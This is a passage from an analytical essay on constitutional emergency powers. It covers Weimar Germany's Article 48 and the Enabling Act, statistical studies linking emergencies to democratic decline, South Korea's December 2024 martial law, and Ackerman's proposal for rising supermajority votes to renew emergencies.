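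By the end of August 1932, the threat to dissolve the Reichstag again was so well known that John Heartfield used it as the caption for a photomontage, which the Museum de Fundatie describes. On 12 September the deputies voted by 512 to 42 to repeal Papen's latest economic decree and withdraw confidence from his government. Papen had already laid a dissolution order on the table, and the government treated the vote as void. Hindenburg's stated reason for the dissolution was the danger that the Reichstag would demand the repeal of the decree, whereas in 1930 he had waited for the Reichstag to vote before dissolving it.

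### The decree of 28 February 1933

Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933, in a cabinet where Nazis were a minority. The ministers discussed an enabling act that afternoon. According to the minutes Schneider quotes, the Nationalist leader Alfred Hugenberg thought the Reichstag could pass one after the government had suppressed the Communists. Hitler feared that an immediate ban on their party would provoke a general strike. Two days later Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag again.

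The Reichstag burned on the night of 27 February, and the government blamed the Communists. The next day Hindenburg signed the Reichstag Fire Decree. It suspended all seven rights that Article 48 allowed him to suspend, until further notice, so the police could hold people without charge and ban newspapers and meetings during an election campaign. It also allowed the cabinet to take over a state's powers temporarily if that state failed to do what was needed to restore order.

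The cabinet itself decided whether a state had failed. In early March it used this clause to install commissioners in Bavaria, Saxony, Württemberg and six other states that the Nazis did not yet control. No Reichstag was sitting that could revoke the decree, and the one that met later that month never did. A senior official of Hindenburg's later claimed that the government had repealed the decree soon afterwards, but Schneider corrects him, noting that nobody ever repealed or even narrowed it. The decree was formally a temporary measure under Article 48, but by Schmitt's own distinction it belonged to a sovereign dictatorship, because the party that held the power also decided when the emergency would end.

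### How the Enabling Act got its two-thirds majority

The Nazis and their Nationalist allies won 340 of the 647 seats on 5 March. That was enough to pass ordinary laws, but Hitler wanted an act that would let his cabinet make laws without parliament, even laws that departed from the constitution. For such an act, Article 76 required two-thirds of all deputies, or 432, to be present, and two-thirds of those present to vote in favour. The Reichsrat also had to approve the act by a two-thirds majority.

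On 15 March the interior minister, Wilhelm Frick, explained these numbers to the cabinet. He suggested banning the Communist Party and perhaps putting its remaining supporters in labour camps. Hermann Göring, the president of the Reichstag, proposed expelling some Social Democrats from the chamber, but Schneider points out that this would have made the 432 harder to reach. Frick then found a better solution, a new rule of procedure that would count deputies as present if they stayed away without an excuse, with Göring judging the excuses. When the Reichstag met on 23 March, only the Social Democrats spoke against the rule. In Schneider's view, the Reichstag abandoned the Weimar constitution with that vote, before it reached the Enabling Act.

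The act passed by 444 votes to 94. All 81 Communists were absent because the government had arrested most of them and barred the rest. Of the 120 Social Democrats, 26 were also absent, and the other 94 cast all the votes against. The table uses Schneider's figures to test whether these absences decided the result. It changes the attendance, the votes of the 72 Centre deputies who supported the act, or both.

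| Case | Votes in favour | Deputies present | Votes needed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 444 | 538 | 359 | Passes by 85 |
| All 647 attend, and every absentee votes no | 444 | 647 | 432 | Passes by 12 |
| Same attendance as on the day, but the Centre votes no | 372 | 538 | 359 | Passes by 13 |
| The missing Social Democrats attend, and the Centre votes no | 372 | 564 | 376 | Fails by 4 |
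| All 647 attend, and the Centre votes no with the absentees | 372 | 647 | 432 | Fails by 60 |

With the Centre's support, the act would have passed even in a full chamber, and with so many opponents missing, including the Communists, it would have passed even if the Centre had voted against it. To defeat the act in a vote, its opponents needed the Centre on their side and at least 21 of the 109 missing deputies back in the chamber. A boycott by the Social Democrats and the Centre would have been more effective, because it would have left only 372 deputies present, 60 fewer than Article 76 required. Frick's new rule was meant to stop such a boycott from working.

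These calculations assume that deputies would have voted the same way in other circumstances, which is doubtful. They had just been through an election in which the police could close opposition newspapers, and the atmosphere in the chamber was threatening. Schneider replies that deputies could still choose, because the Social Democrats faced at least as much pressure as anyone and voted no.

The decree of 28 February also helped produce the two-thirds majority by giving the government something to bargain with. Brüning, by then an ordinary Centre deputy, later recalled that in return for its votes his party had asked Hitler for a letter promising to lift the decree's restrictions on civil liberties. Hitler and Frick agreed in conversation, but the letter never came. Schneider thinks Brüning misremembered the timing but has no doubt that there were negotiations. The government could thus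 gain a much larger power by offering to give up a temporary one, without giving it up.

Emergency powers also helped the act pass the Reichsrat, which approved it unanimously that evening. By then the Nazis controlled every state government, in many cases through commissioners installed under the decree. Papen's representatives cast Prussia's 13 government votes, which the court had said a commissioner could not control. A Reich commissioner in Saxony directed another seven. Blocking the act required 23 votes, so these 20 could not have stopped it alone. Schneider could not establish whether any other votes had the same defect.

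### From four years to twelve

Most constitutional lawyers of the time would have accepted the content of the Enabling Act. Anschütz read Article 48 narrowly, but he believed that a two-thirds majority could change anything in the constitution, including democracy. Schmitt rejected that narrow reading of Article 48, but had argued in 1928 that amendments must leave the identity of the constitution intact. The Nazis benefited from the wider reading of both Article 48 and Article 76, which governed amendments.

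The act did contain safeguards. It was to expire after four years, or earlier if another government replaced the present one. It protected the Reichstag and the Reichsrat as institutions, and also the rights of the president. None of this lasted:

- Hugenberg left the cabinet in June 1933, but officials and lawyers took the view that the government was the same as long as Hitler was chancellor.
- In July 1933 the cabinet banned every party except the Nazis, so the Reichstag survived only as an audience.
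- The government abolished the Reichsrat in February 1934, with the Reichsrat's own consent.
- In August 1934, when Hindenburg died, the cabinet merged his office with Hitler's.
- The all-Nazi Reichstag extended the act in 1937 and 1939, and Hitler extended it himself in 1943.

The first enabling act of 1923 was to lapse if the government or its party composition changed, so it ended when the Social Democrats left the cabinet, even though the chancellor stayed. The expiry clause in the 1933 act did not mention party composition. Better wording would hardly have stopped Hitler, but it would have made his lawyers' task harder.

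The cabinet issued 218 laws under the act in 1933 alone. Over the next twelve years, the Reichstag passed only seven laws, two of which extended the act. Schneider thinks the legal form mattered even more than these numbers indicate. He agrees with Arnold Brecht, a senior official of the deposed Prussian government, that judges and civil servants would probably have defended the republic against an open coup. But they felt bound to obey because Hitler had been lawfully appointed and parliament had voted for the act.

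### Was the constitution to blame?

The case against the constitution's design is that two ordinary powers became dangerous when combined. Many democracies let the head of state dissolve parliament so that voters can settle a dispute, and many allow emergency decrees. Germany's president held both powers and could dissolve parliament to escape its check on his decrees. Stibbe warns more generally about emergency powers outside parliament's control. If the executive needs no prior consent, or can dissolve parliament to nullify a later vote, emergency rule can easily become normal, as it did between 1930 and 1933.

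But Ebert had the same two powers, and the republic survived his presidency. Hindenburg's advisers wanted a government that did not depend on the Reichstag, and they offered Brüning the emergency decrees they had denied his Social Democratic predecessor. The constitution did not oblige Hindenburg to drop Brüning while the Reichstag still tolerated him, or to appoint Hitler. The comparison with Ebert is imperfect, though, because in 1923 he could still find two-thirds of the Reichstag to support a republican government.

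By July 1932 no government could have found a dependable democratic majority. The Nazis and Communists together held 319 of the 608 seats, and they still held more than half after the November election. They could bring down any cabinet but would never form one together. This explains much about the republic's last six months, but not why rule by decree began in 1930, when the two parties held only 66 of 491 seats. Hindenburg then repeatedly dissolved parliament, which gave them three elections in just over two years, at the depth of the Depression. A regular election was due by 1932 anyway, so they would have made some of their gains without the dissolutions.

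Enabling acts were also partly to blame. In 1930 the Swedish political scientist Herbert Tingsten warned that such laws could spread beyond their original purpose and sideline parliaments altogether. Under Article 48 alone, Hitler would still have needed Hindenburg's signature, but the Enabling Act removed that requirement. A law of the same type had expired on time in 1924, but by 1933 emergency powers had already been used to remove the people who could have enforced the limits. Most plausibly, the constitution made a dictatorship easy to build, and Hindenburg and his circle chose to let Hitler build it.

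Nazi lawyers claimed that Hitler was only continuing his predecessors' government by decree. An article in Justice replies that the earlier decrees were meant to save democracy and Hitler's to destroy it. That is a fair answer for Ebert, but it is much less convincing for Papen, who had used Article 48 to remove the largest democratic government in Germany.

The republic also needed emergency powers to defend itself. Ebert relied on them in 1923, and in April 1932 Brüning's government used Article 48 to ban the SA. Papen lifted the ban two months later. In January 1933 Kurt von Schleicher, Papen's successor as chancellor, asked Hindenburg to dissolve the Reichstag and postpone the election beyond the sixty days that Article 25 allowed. This would have kept the Nazis out of office for a time, but it would have broken the constitution, and leaders of both the Centre and the Social Democrats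 warned against it. Hindenburg refused. On 28 January he also refused Schleicher an ordinary dissolution, which the constitution permitted, but he granted one to Hitler four days later.

It is uncertain whether Schleicher's plan would have saved anything. He was a general with no party behind him and little attachment to parliamentary government. After an exercise two months earlier, the army had concluded that its troops could not keep order if Nazis and Communists rose against the government at the same time.

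## Do emergency powers usually weaken democracies?

Weimar became the standard warning about emergency powers because it ended so badly, which also makes it a poor guide to what usually happens. At least 137 countries declared an emergency between 1985 and 2014, according to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, a chapter of a 2024 book by the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt. Many democracies have come through emergencies without breaking down, so it is more useful to ask how much declaring an emergency raises the risk of dictatorship than whether it can lead to one.

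### Sixty democracies, 1974 to 2016

In *When Democracy has a Fever*, Lührmann and Rooney (2019) tried to measure whether states of emergency weaken democracy, using data on sixty democracies. They counted a country as being in an emergency if its government had formally declared one, according to two existing sources. For democratic decline they used V-Dem, a University of Gothenburg project that draws on the judgements of more than 3,000 country experts. They found 54 cases in which a democracy eroded substantially or broke down. A few were sudden, as in a military coup, but in most, elected rulers gradually removed the limits on their own power.

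The two political scientists then compared how likely democracies were to decline with and without an emergency, adjusting for other things that affect democracies, such as economic development and inequality. They report in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019) that democracies under an emergency were 59 per cent more likely to decline. This is a relative figure, so if four democracies in a hundred would have declined without an emergency, about six in a hundred would decline with one.

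A year later, the second edition of *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney 2020) put the figure at 75 per cent, or seven in a hundred on the same assumption. It again covers sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016, so the increase must come from changes to the data or the statistical model, not from more recent emergencies. Because such changes can move the estimate by 16 points, it is safer to read both figures as "substantially more likely" than to rely on either number.

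Good Authority also reports that 86 per cent of the declines that coincided with an emergency ended in the collapse of democracy. To judge whether emergencies make collapse more likely, we need to compare this figure with the rate for declines that happened without one. Dagan and Benvenisty (2026), in *Autocratization and States of Emergency*, regard any gradual dismantling of a democracy as fatal unless something stops it. If they are right, much of the 86 per cent reflects how dangerous these declines are in general.

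### What the correlation cannot show

Wars and uprisings can weaken a democracy on their own, and they also lead governments to declare emergencies. To see how much this could distort the figures, suppose researchers observe 5,000 years of democratic government, added up across all countries. A crisis occurs in 1,000 of these years, and governments declare an emergency in half of those. They also declare emergencies in 5 per cent of calm years. Democracy declines in 10 per cent of crisis years and 4 per cent of calm years, whether or not the government declares an emergency.

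| | Years with an emergency | Declines | Years without an emergency | Declines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | 500 | 50 | 500 | 50 |
| Calm | 200 | 8 | 3,800 | 152 |
| Total | 700 | 58 (8.3%) | 4,300 | 202 (4.7%) |

In this example, decline is 76 per cent more likely in years with an emergency, even though emergencies do no harm. The difference arises entirely because most emergencies fall in crisis years, when decline is more likely anyway.

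Researchers can remove this distortion by comparing crisis years only with other crisis years, or by adjusting for crises in a statistical model. Lührmann and Rooney describe adjustments for a similar problem, which is that poor or unequal countries might declare more emergencies and also lose their democracies more often. But researchers can adjust only for things that somebody has measured, and a leader's intentions are very hard to measure. A president who already plans to stay in power permanently is more likely to declare an emergency, and would probably damage democracy by other means even without one.

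The 2019 edition compares an emergency to a fever, since it may be a symptom of a seriously ill democracy and may also speed up the illness. The 2020 abstract omits this comparison and calls the evidence strong, but claims only that emergencies bypass democratic processes in ways that "might inspire democratic decline".

A crisis may also weaken democracy in ways that don't depend on emergency powers. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, an essay on how terrorist attacks lead to democratic decline, considers emergency powers as one possible path, but tentatively concludes that attacks do more harm by speeding up the growth of the state and corroding democratic politics. If so, a country could suffer the same decline whether or not its government declared an emergency.

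However, adjusting for crises can hide some of the harm that emergency powers do. *Emergency Powers in Democratic States and the Outbreak of Conflict*, which examines 147 constitutions and more than 500 amendments, argues that these powers give leaders a reason to invite the crises that allow their use. If a president provokes unrest to declare an emergency, the unrest is part of the harm, but a model that adjusts for unrest would leave it out. The true effect could therefore be smaller or larger than the published estimates.

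### Disasters and political conflict

Leaders cannot cause natural disasters, so emergencies declared after them help to separate the effects of emergency powers from the intentions of the people who use them. In *The abuse of emergency provisions*, Peltz compared types of emergency in consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018. Democratic decline was associated with emergencies declared over domestic events of human origin, but not with those declared after natural disasters.

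This is good evidence that using emergency powers doesn't automatically damage a democracy, but it doesn't show that they are harmless in a political conflict. A flood emergency may cover only one region, people can see when the water has gone, and arresting the opposition would do nothing to help. During a mass protest, the government can present its opponents as the emergency.

Peltz also found that abuse was less likely where a country had an independent high court, opposition parties able to investigate and oversee the government, and suitably designed emergency provisions. The court and the opposition may protect democracy directly by blocking or exposing unlawful decrees. But a government that plans to abuse an emergency has good reason to weaken both beforehand, so their strength may partly be a sign that the government had no such plan.

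### The designs that most countries chose

France introduced the first modern constitutional emergency provisions in 1795, and about 90 per cent of constitutions now have them. Only seventeen countries have ever dropped theirs, and all but Austria later adopted new ones. Bjørnskov and Voigt report in *State of Emergency* that half of the governments with such provisions used them during the pandemic. They also count at least 125 governments that declared a health emergency, a larger number, probably because it includes declarations under ordinary laws.

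*The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* also traces how the provisions have changed. The figures come from several datasets, so the table's rows are not strictly comparable.

| Provision | Earlier share of constitutions | Later share |
|---|---|---|
| Head of state may declare an emergency | 59% (1950) | 81% (2017) |
| Another body must approve the declaration | 44% (1950) | 56% (2017) |
| Legislature itself declares the emergency | 4% (1979) | 10% (2010) |
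| Fixed period, with the legislature's approval for an extension | 19% (1979) | 36% (2017) |
| Explicit ban on dissolving the legislature | 4% (1979) | 15% (2017) |
| Government may suspend some rights | 70% (1950) | 69% (2017) |

The most common design still lets the head of state judge whether there is an emergency, as Article 48 did. Leaders can also find a reason to declare one more easily than they used to. Out of six possible grounds, such as war, natural disaster and general danger, the average constitution named about one in 1950 and between one and two in 2011. But unlike Article 48, more than half of constitutions now require another body's approval, most often that of a chamber of the legislature.

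No emergency provisions adopted before 1950 explicitly banned dissolving parliament during an emergency, the move that defeated the Reichstag's check in July 1930. Only 15 per cent of provisions do so today. The lack of a ban is not always a danger, because some heads of state can never dissolve the legislature.

Bjørnskov and Voigt combine the main features into an index from 0 to 1, where 1 means the constitution places no effective limit on the executive. Half of the index covers how easily the government can declare an emergency, and the other half what it gains by doing so. Ghana scored 0.14 at independence in 1957 and 0.51 under its 1969 constitution, which let the head of government declare an emergency. Hungary's 2011 constitution scored 0.71.

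Democracies and autocracies both average 0.31 on the index. An autocrat can ignore limits that a democratic government has to obey, so similar constitutional texts may work very differently in practice. The index also adds its six components with equal weight, because there is no accepted theory of which matter most. This is reasonable for comparing hundreds of constitutions, but it treats the power to dissolve parliament as a fixed amount of extra danger. In Weimar, that power was much more dangerous because it also disabled the check on every other emergency power.

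Even so, constitutional limits seem to affect how democratic governments behave. *Terrorism and emergency constitutions in the Muslim world* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2021) cites earlier research finding that emergency provisions effectively constrained these governments after terrorist attacks.

### Five democracies in decline

Statistics of this kind rarely show what a government did with its emergency powers. Dagan and Benvenisty examined five countries in more detail: Hungary, India, South Korea, Turkey and Venezuela. Each had been a democracy for at least 15 consecutive years before its decline began. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Summary* of their study, only South Korea still counts as a democracy on V-Dem's index.

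Turkey comes closest to the pattern of 1933. After a failed coup in 2016, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan declared an emergency that allowed him to issue decrees with the force of law. Good Authority reports that his government jailed more than 40,000 people accused of plotting a coup and dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs. While the emergency restricted political activity, the country adopted a constitutional system that moved power from parliament to the president. The emergency ended in 2018, but the new system allowed Erdoğan to keep governing by decree.

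In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's government rewrote the emergency rules several times, starting early. It also created new types of emergency by ordinary law, including one for migration. From 2015 the country was under one extended emergency after another, sometimes several at once, and the government used the powers for purposes unrelated to the crisis. Orbán's intentions clearly came before most of the emergencies, which supports the suspicion that emergencies are often a symptom of democratic decline. But he is unlikely to have kept rewriting the rules if they had been of no use to him.

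A government can also get the same powers without declaring an emergency. In Venezuela, a temporary enabling law of 2000 let President Hugo Chávez make laws by decree, and he issued 49. In India, Narendra Modi's government used formal emergency powers mainly in states governed by the opposition, but it also relied on repeated presidential orders that the Israel Democracy Institute describes as undeclared rule by decree. A study that counts only declared emergencies will classify such periods as free of emergency powers, which tends to make those powers look safer than they are.

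Dagan and Benvenisty chose only countries where democracy had already declined substantially. Their comparison can therefore show how emergency powers speed up a decline, but not how often these powers start one. Dagan and Benvenisty accept that many democracies survive emergencies. They also set aside self-coups, in which an elected leader seizes full control in one move, for instance by shutting parliament. They consider the danger of a self-coup close to zero in a stable and healthy democracy. South Korea had been a democracy for decades when its president attempted something very similar, though Dagan and Benvenisty date the start of its decline to 2013.

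### South Korea, December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television shortly before 10.30 p.m. on 3 December 2024. He complained that the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly, was paralysing his government by cutting the budget and impeaching officials. He also claimed to be protecting the country from "anti-state forces".

Article 77 of the constitution allows martial law in a war, an armed conflict or a similar national emergency, if the president needs troops to meet a military necessity or keep public order. The president must notify the Assembly without delay, and must lift martial law if a majority of all Assembly members demands it. Yoon declared the stricter of two forms, which lets the government take special measures affecting several freedoms and the powers of the executive and the courts. The article doesn't mention the Assembly's powers. The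 president can't dissolve the Assembly either, because the 1987 constitution abolished that power.

There was no war or uprising, so in practice the trigger was a political deadlock, as it had been for Brüning in July 1930. Hindenburg could lawfully dissolve the legislature, but Yoon couldn't, so he tried to stop it from meeting. A martial law order banned political activity, and the military was ordered to seize the buildings of the Assembly and the election commission. The Israel Democracy Institute points out that if parliamentary activity had stopped, only the president could have ended martial law.

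Police closed the gates of the Assembly, and some legislators climbed the fence to get in. Crowds gathered outside. Staff had barricaded the corridors of the main building. Soldiers broke windows to enter it, but did not fire on anyone or clear the chamber. At about 1 a.m. the 190 members present voted unanimously to lift martial law, and the soldiers began to leave. Yoon announced at about 4.30 a.m. that he would comply, six hours after his declaration.

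The Assembly impeached him on 14 December. On 4 April 2025 the Constitutional Court unanimously removed him from office, ruling that the conditions for martial law had not existed and that he had used troops to obstruct the Assembly. In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced him to life imprisonment for leading an insurrection, a verdict he could appeal.

Article 77 helped the legislators in several ways that night. It required 151 votes from the 300 members, which the opposition could reach without the president's party, although 18 of that party's members also voted to end martial law. The legislators did not have to prove that there was no emergency or wait for a court, which had taken three months in the Prussian case of 1932. The rule also made clear to soldiers and officials what the law now required. Without it, the same 190 legislators could have condemned martial law, but Yoon would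 have had no specific duty to end it.

The rule worked only if enough members could reach the chamber. If the police and army had kept out another 40, the remaining 150 would have been one vote short. Yoon therefore didn't need to win over a single legislator to defeat the check, because a member locked outside had the same effect on the result as one who supported martial law. The Israel Democracy Institute credits the outcome to rapid public mobilisation, the efforts of parliamentary staff and some hesitation within the security forces. More determined soldiers might have cleared the building before the vote. The rule still depended on the army after the vote, since Article 77 obliges the president to comply but cannot force him to.

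A legislature can make such a blockade harder by arranging in advance to meet elsewhere or vote remotely. The institute recommends, more generally, that democracies have safeguards that still work during a war or other national crisis. No voting procedure would have been enough if the army had been willing to use force and ignore the result.

In South Korea, a president who had lost control of parliament used emergency powers to try to silence it, and narrowly failed. The case counts against the claim that such powers usually destroy democracies, but it fits the claim that they raise the risk. The wider evidence also supports the second claim, mainly in political conflicts and where courts or opposition parties are weak. Nobody has yet shown how much of the added risk comes from the powers themselves rather than from the crises and leaders that lead to their use.

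## Can voting rules keep emergency powers temporary?

*The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) proposed that the vote needed to extend a state of emergency should get harder to win as time passes. Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, was writing after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and expected more of them. He thought a government would need unusual powers for a few months after each attack, chiefly to detain suspects on weaker evidence than courts normally accept, but he feared that without firm limits the powers would outlast the need.

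One of Ackerman's models was the Roman dictatorship. By his account, about ninety men held the office over three hundred years, and none stayed beyond the six-month limit. The consuls who appointed a dictator could not appoint themselves, so they had little reason to exaggerate a crisis. A modern president or prime minister stays in office during an emergency and gains power from it, so he looked for a different check.

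### Ackerman's escalator

He called his rule a supermajoritarian escalator. A supermajority is any required share of votes larger than a simple majority. The executive may act alone only until the legislature can meet and consider the matter. After that, the emergency expires unless the legislature renews it, and each renewal needs more support than the last, up to 80 per cent. The last column of the table shows how many opponents it takes to end the emergency in a 100-member legislature if everyone votes.

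| Period | Approval needed | Opponents who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| First week, or two weeks if the legislature is not in session | None; the executive acts alone | No vote yet |
| Next two or three months | Simple majority | 50 |
| Next two months | 60% | 41 |
| Next two months | 70% | 31 |
| Every two months after that | 80% | 21 |

The 80 per cent requirement first applies six or seven months after the legislature's first vote. If a renewal fails, the threshold comes down as slowly as it went up, so the government can't declare a new emergency the next day with a bare majority. After a failure at 80 per cent, the government would need 70 per cent two months later, and so on down to a simple majority.

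Ackerman's proposal allows emergency powers only after a major attack has happened. He rejects the looser test of a "clear and present danger" because security services always describe threats as serious, so a leader could cite their reports to justify an emergency at almost any time. *This Is Not a War* (Ackerman, 2004), his reply to critics, also cites India, where Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared an emergency in 1975 after a court found her guilty of electoral wrongdoing.

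A legislature can't judge whether to renew an emergency if the executive controls the evidence. A rising threshold makes this worse, since a government that needs opposition votes has more reason to hide its mistakes. Ackerman therefore gives opposition parties a majority on the oversight committees. The opposition nominates three candidates for each chair, and the governing party picks one. The executive must give these committees immediate access to all documents. The committees decide what to publish and report to the other legislators before each vote, in secret session if necessary. When the emergency ends, an inquiry with an opposition chair and majority has a year to publish its findings.

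### How delay works against the executive

Under Article 48 of the Weimar constitution and South Korea's martial law rule, an emergency continues until the legislature ends it. Opponents have to assemble a majority, get it into the chamber and hold a vote, so anything that obstructs them helps the executive. If the emergency has an expiry date, the executive is the one who needs a vote, to extend it. In December 2024 South Korea's president stood to gain from keeping legislators out of their chamber, but under Ackerman's rule he would soon have needed them there to vote for an extension.

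Expiry also changes the effect of deadlock. The emergency panel described earlier gained power when the ordinary approvers could not agree, so its members had a reason to block decisions. Under the escalator, disagreement ends the emergency power.

A rule that required a simple majority every two months would do this too. The higher percentages help when the governing party has a majority and votes as a bloc, because they force it to keep winning over opponents. Ackerman expects this to make the government milder from the start, since it knows it will need those votes later. He also thinks the timing suits cautious politicians, who can vote for the emergency in the first weeks, when it would pass anyway, and say after two renewals that they have done enough.

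He considers whether enough legislators would ever defect. In the Congress that passed the USA PATRIOT Act, the surveillance law that followed the 2001 attacks, 115 members of the House of Representatives had sided with the American Civil Liberties Union on at least 80 per cent of fifteen issues. At the last stage, 88 opponents would be enough to defeat a renewal if all 435 members voted. This is encouraging, but voting on a civil liberties bill is easier than voting to release suspected terrorists.

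The required percentage should be a share of all members, as it is in South Africa. If it is a share of the votes cast, the government can reach it by arresting its opponents or locking them out.

But a small minority can then end emergency powers that are still needed, or demand favours for renewing them. Ackerman's plan reduces this danger a little by forbidding censorship, because an opposition that had lost its right to speak would have a reason to vote against renewal just to get that right back. He also designed the plan for terrorist attacks, which he did not expect to threaten the existence of the state. Giving a fifth of the legislature a veto over the government's powers would be much harder to defend during an invasion.

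### Should a constitution provide for emergencies at all?

In *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (2004), Laurence Tribe of Harvard and Patrick Gudridge of the University of Miami think the whole approach is a mistake. They object to suspending ordinary constitutional law for a period and then restoring it. That law is a connected body of arguments about rights and their limits, built up through past conflicts, and they doubt that a crisis makes it so useless that a country should do without it.

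Tribe and Gudridge also argue that courts need to remember how they once justified a terrible wrong, because that memory helps them recognise the next one. In 1944 the US Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of Japanese Americans from their homes on the west coast. Justice Robert Jackson warned in dissent that the ruling would lie about like a loaded weapon for any later government that claimed an urgent need. Treating emergencies as separate from ordinary law would seem to remove that danger, since nothing done in an emergency would count as a precedent for normal times, but it could also make it easier for courts to forget what they had justified.

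Ackerman replies that without a category between crime and war, presidents will choose war, and a war on terrorism has no obvious end. He would also keep the courts involved by requiring a prosecutor to state the grounds for each detention to a judge and, after 45 days, to have the ordinary level of evidence.

This dispute matters little in most countries, because their constitutions already provide for emergencies, but it matters more in the United States. Tribe and Gudridge argue that if Ackerman's law permits only what the US constitution already permits, it adds nothing, and if it permits more, Congress can't pass it as an ordinary law. The closest existing constitutional power would be suspending habeas corpus, the right to have a judge review one's detention. The constitution allows that suspension only in a rebellion or invasion. This objection is a serious problem for mass detention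 but a smaller one for a rule about renewing powers that Congress has lent to the president, although Tribe and Gudridge also question whether a statute can impose supermajority votes on Congress.

They also predict that votes to declare emergencies could become a formality, and they cite research on juries to suggest that large majorities may pressure doubters into going along. Ackerman answers that jurors are novices, while politicians are used to pressure and will have to face constituents who have spent weeks in detention. His answer seems right for individual politicians in a competitive system, but it applies less to a legislature whose members owe their seats to one leader.

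A critical review in The New York Review of Books points out that officials could avoid the escalator by relying on other laws. Ackerman accepts the point and proposes repealing enough of them that the executive would have clearly less power outside a declared emergency than within one. Otherwise, no president would bother to declare an emergency. His plan therefore depends on a large and unpopular repeal effort as well as a voting rule.

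### Who would adopt such a rule?

In *Self-Defeating Proposals* (2006), Harvard law professor Adrian Vermeule argues that Ackerman's diagnosis rules out Ackerman's own remedy. Vermeule calls a proposal self-defeating when, by the proposer's own account, the people who would have to carry it out are unwilling or unable to do so. In a simplified example from Posner and Vermeule's *Inside or Outside the System?*, a scholar claims that all officials try to maximise their power, then asks judges to restrain them, forgetting that judges are officials.

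Applied to the escalator, the argument is that a country needs the rule because presidents exploit fear and legislators give in to it. But such a president won't sign a law limiting emergency powers, and such legislators won't pass it over a veto. Even if the law passed, somebody would have to enforce it. Vermeule, in *Optimizing Constitutionalism*, says that the conditions that make a precaution necessary also give people reasons to ignore it. His example is judges who are supposed to demand clear authorisation from Congress for emergency measures. In a crisis they fear the consequences of saying no, and tend to find that authorisation in any statute that looks relevant.

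The argument depends on people's motives staying the same, but Ackerman argues that panic passes. A legislator who would vote for almost anything in the week after an attack may think differently two years later, especially if her party might be in opposition next time. For this reason, Ackerman wanted Congress to write the law in a calm period, though he expected President George W. Bush to oppose it bitterly.

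South Africa adopted a rule of this type after apartheid, India after Indira Gandhi's defeat and Poland after the martial law of the 1980s. In each case, many of those who wrote or supported the rule had themselves been subjected to emergency powers. Vermeule's objection is therefore too strong if it means that nobody will adopt such limits, but it explains well why countries usually adopt them only after an abuse. His point about enforcement is harder to answer.

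### Rules in force

The table compares four countries. Germany has two rules because its constitution treats a deadlocked parliament and a military attack separately.

| Rule | To start | To continue | To end early |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, section 37 | President, for up to 21 days | Majority of all Assembly members for the first extension, 60% for later ones; three months at most each time | Assembly can disapprove the declaration |
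| Germany, Article 81 (legislative emergency) | Government, president and the upper house, after the chancellor has lost a confidence vote and the lower house has rejected an urgent bill | Six months at most, once per chancellor | Lower house elects a new chancellor |
| Germany, Articles 115a to 115l (state of defence) | Two-thirds of votes in the lower house, including a majority of its members, and the upper house's consent | No vote and no expiry date | Majorities in both houses |
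| India, Article 352 | President on the cabinet's written advice; within a month, both houses must approve by two-thirds of those voting and a majority of all members | The same majorities every six months | Simple majority of the lower house |
| United States, National Emergencies Act | President alone | President alone, once a year | Both houses and the president, or two-thirds of both houses against a veto |

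Of these rules, only South Africa's has a rising threshold, and Ackerman calls it the first in any constitution. The text on Acts Online gives the two percentages, and ICT Policy Africa's *Chapter 2* adds that the Assembly must hold a public debate before each extension. The power to disapprove a declaration comes from the State of Emergency Bill that the South African government introduced in 1997.

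Ackerman worried that 60 per cent was too low for a country where one party regularly won large majorities. An extension needs 240 of the Assembly's 400 votes, and in 1999 the African National Congress (ANC) won 266 seats, enough to renew an emergency indefinitely without other parties' votes. It won 230 seats in 2019 and 159 in 2024. The wording of the rule has not changed since 1996, but the ANC can no longer extend an emergency alone.

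South Africa has never tested the limit. When the pandemic arrived in 2020, the government used an ordinary law to declare a state of disaster instead of a state of emergency. A minister could extend it a month at a time by publishing a notice, and it lasted just over two years without the Assembly voting to renew it. A state of disaster doesn't let the government suspend constitutional rights, but it did allow curfews and a national lockdown. This is a good example of the bypass that Ackerman's critics had in mind.

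Germany's Article 81 is meant for a deadlock like Brüning's in July 1930. The government can pass a bill without the lower house, but only if the upper house agrees and only for six months. Laws made this way can't amend or suspend the constitution. No government has used the article.

The state of defence is hard to start and fairly easy to end. Parliament can't be dissolved while it lasts, which closes the loophole Hindenburg used. If parliament can't meet, a joint committee of 48 members from both houses takes its place. The committee can't amend the constitution, though the two full houses still can. Ackerman objects that the emergency continues until someone gathers the votes to stop it. The rule also extends an expiring parliament's term until six months after the emergency ends, so legislators who expect to lose their seats have a personal reason not to end it, at least while they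 can still argue that the threat exists.

India requires a two-thirds majority from the first vote. The 44th Amendment of 1978 also replaced "internal disturbance", the ground Indira Gandhi had used to declare an emergency, with "armed rebellion". One-tenth of the lower house can now force a special sitting within fourteen days to consider ending an emergency. Without this right, a government with a majority could keep the question off the agenda.

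The new threshold alone would probably not have stopped Gandhi, whose party had won 352 of 518 seats in 1971, just over two-thirds. The narrower grounds for declaring an emergency would have been a bigger obstacle. India has had no national emergency since 1977, but governments have often taken over individual states under a separate article that requires only simple majorities.

### Why ending an American emergency can take two-thirds of Congress

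In the early 1970s, a Senate committee led by Frank Church and Charles Mathias found four emergency declarations still in force in the United States, according to the Cato Institute. Two dated from 1933 and 1950, and President Nixon had made the other two over a postal strike and a balance-of-payments crisis. Together they allowed a president to seize property and restrict travel. Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to bring such powers back under its control.

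The act let a president declare an emergency alone, but Congress could end it with a concurrent resolution, which needs a simple majority in each house and does not go to the president. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress can't change anyone's legal rights by a vote that bypasses the president. This made concurrent resolutions useless for ending emergencies, so in 1985 Congress replaced them with joint resolutions, which a president can veto.

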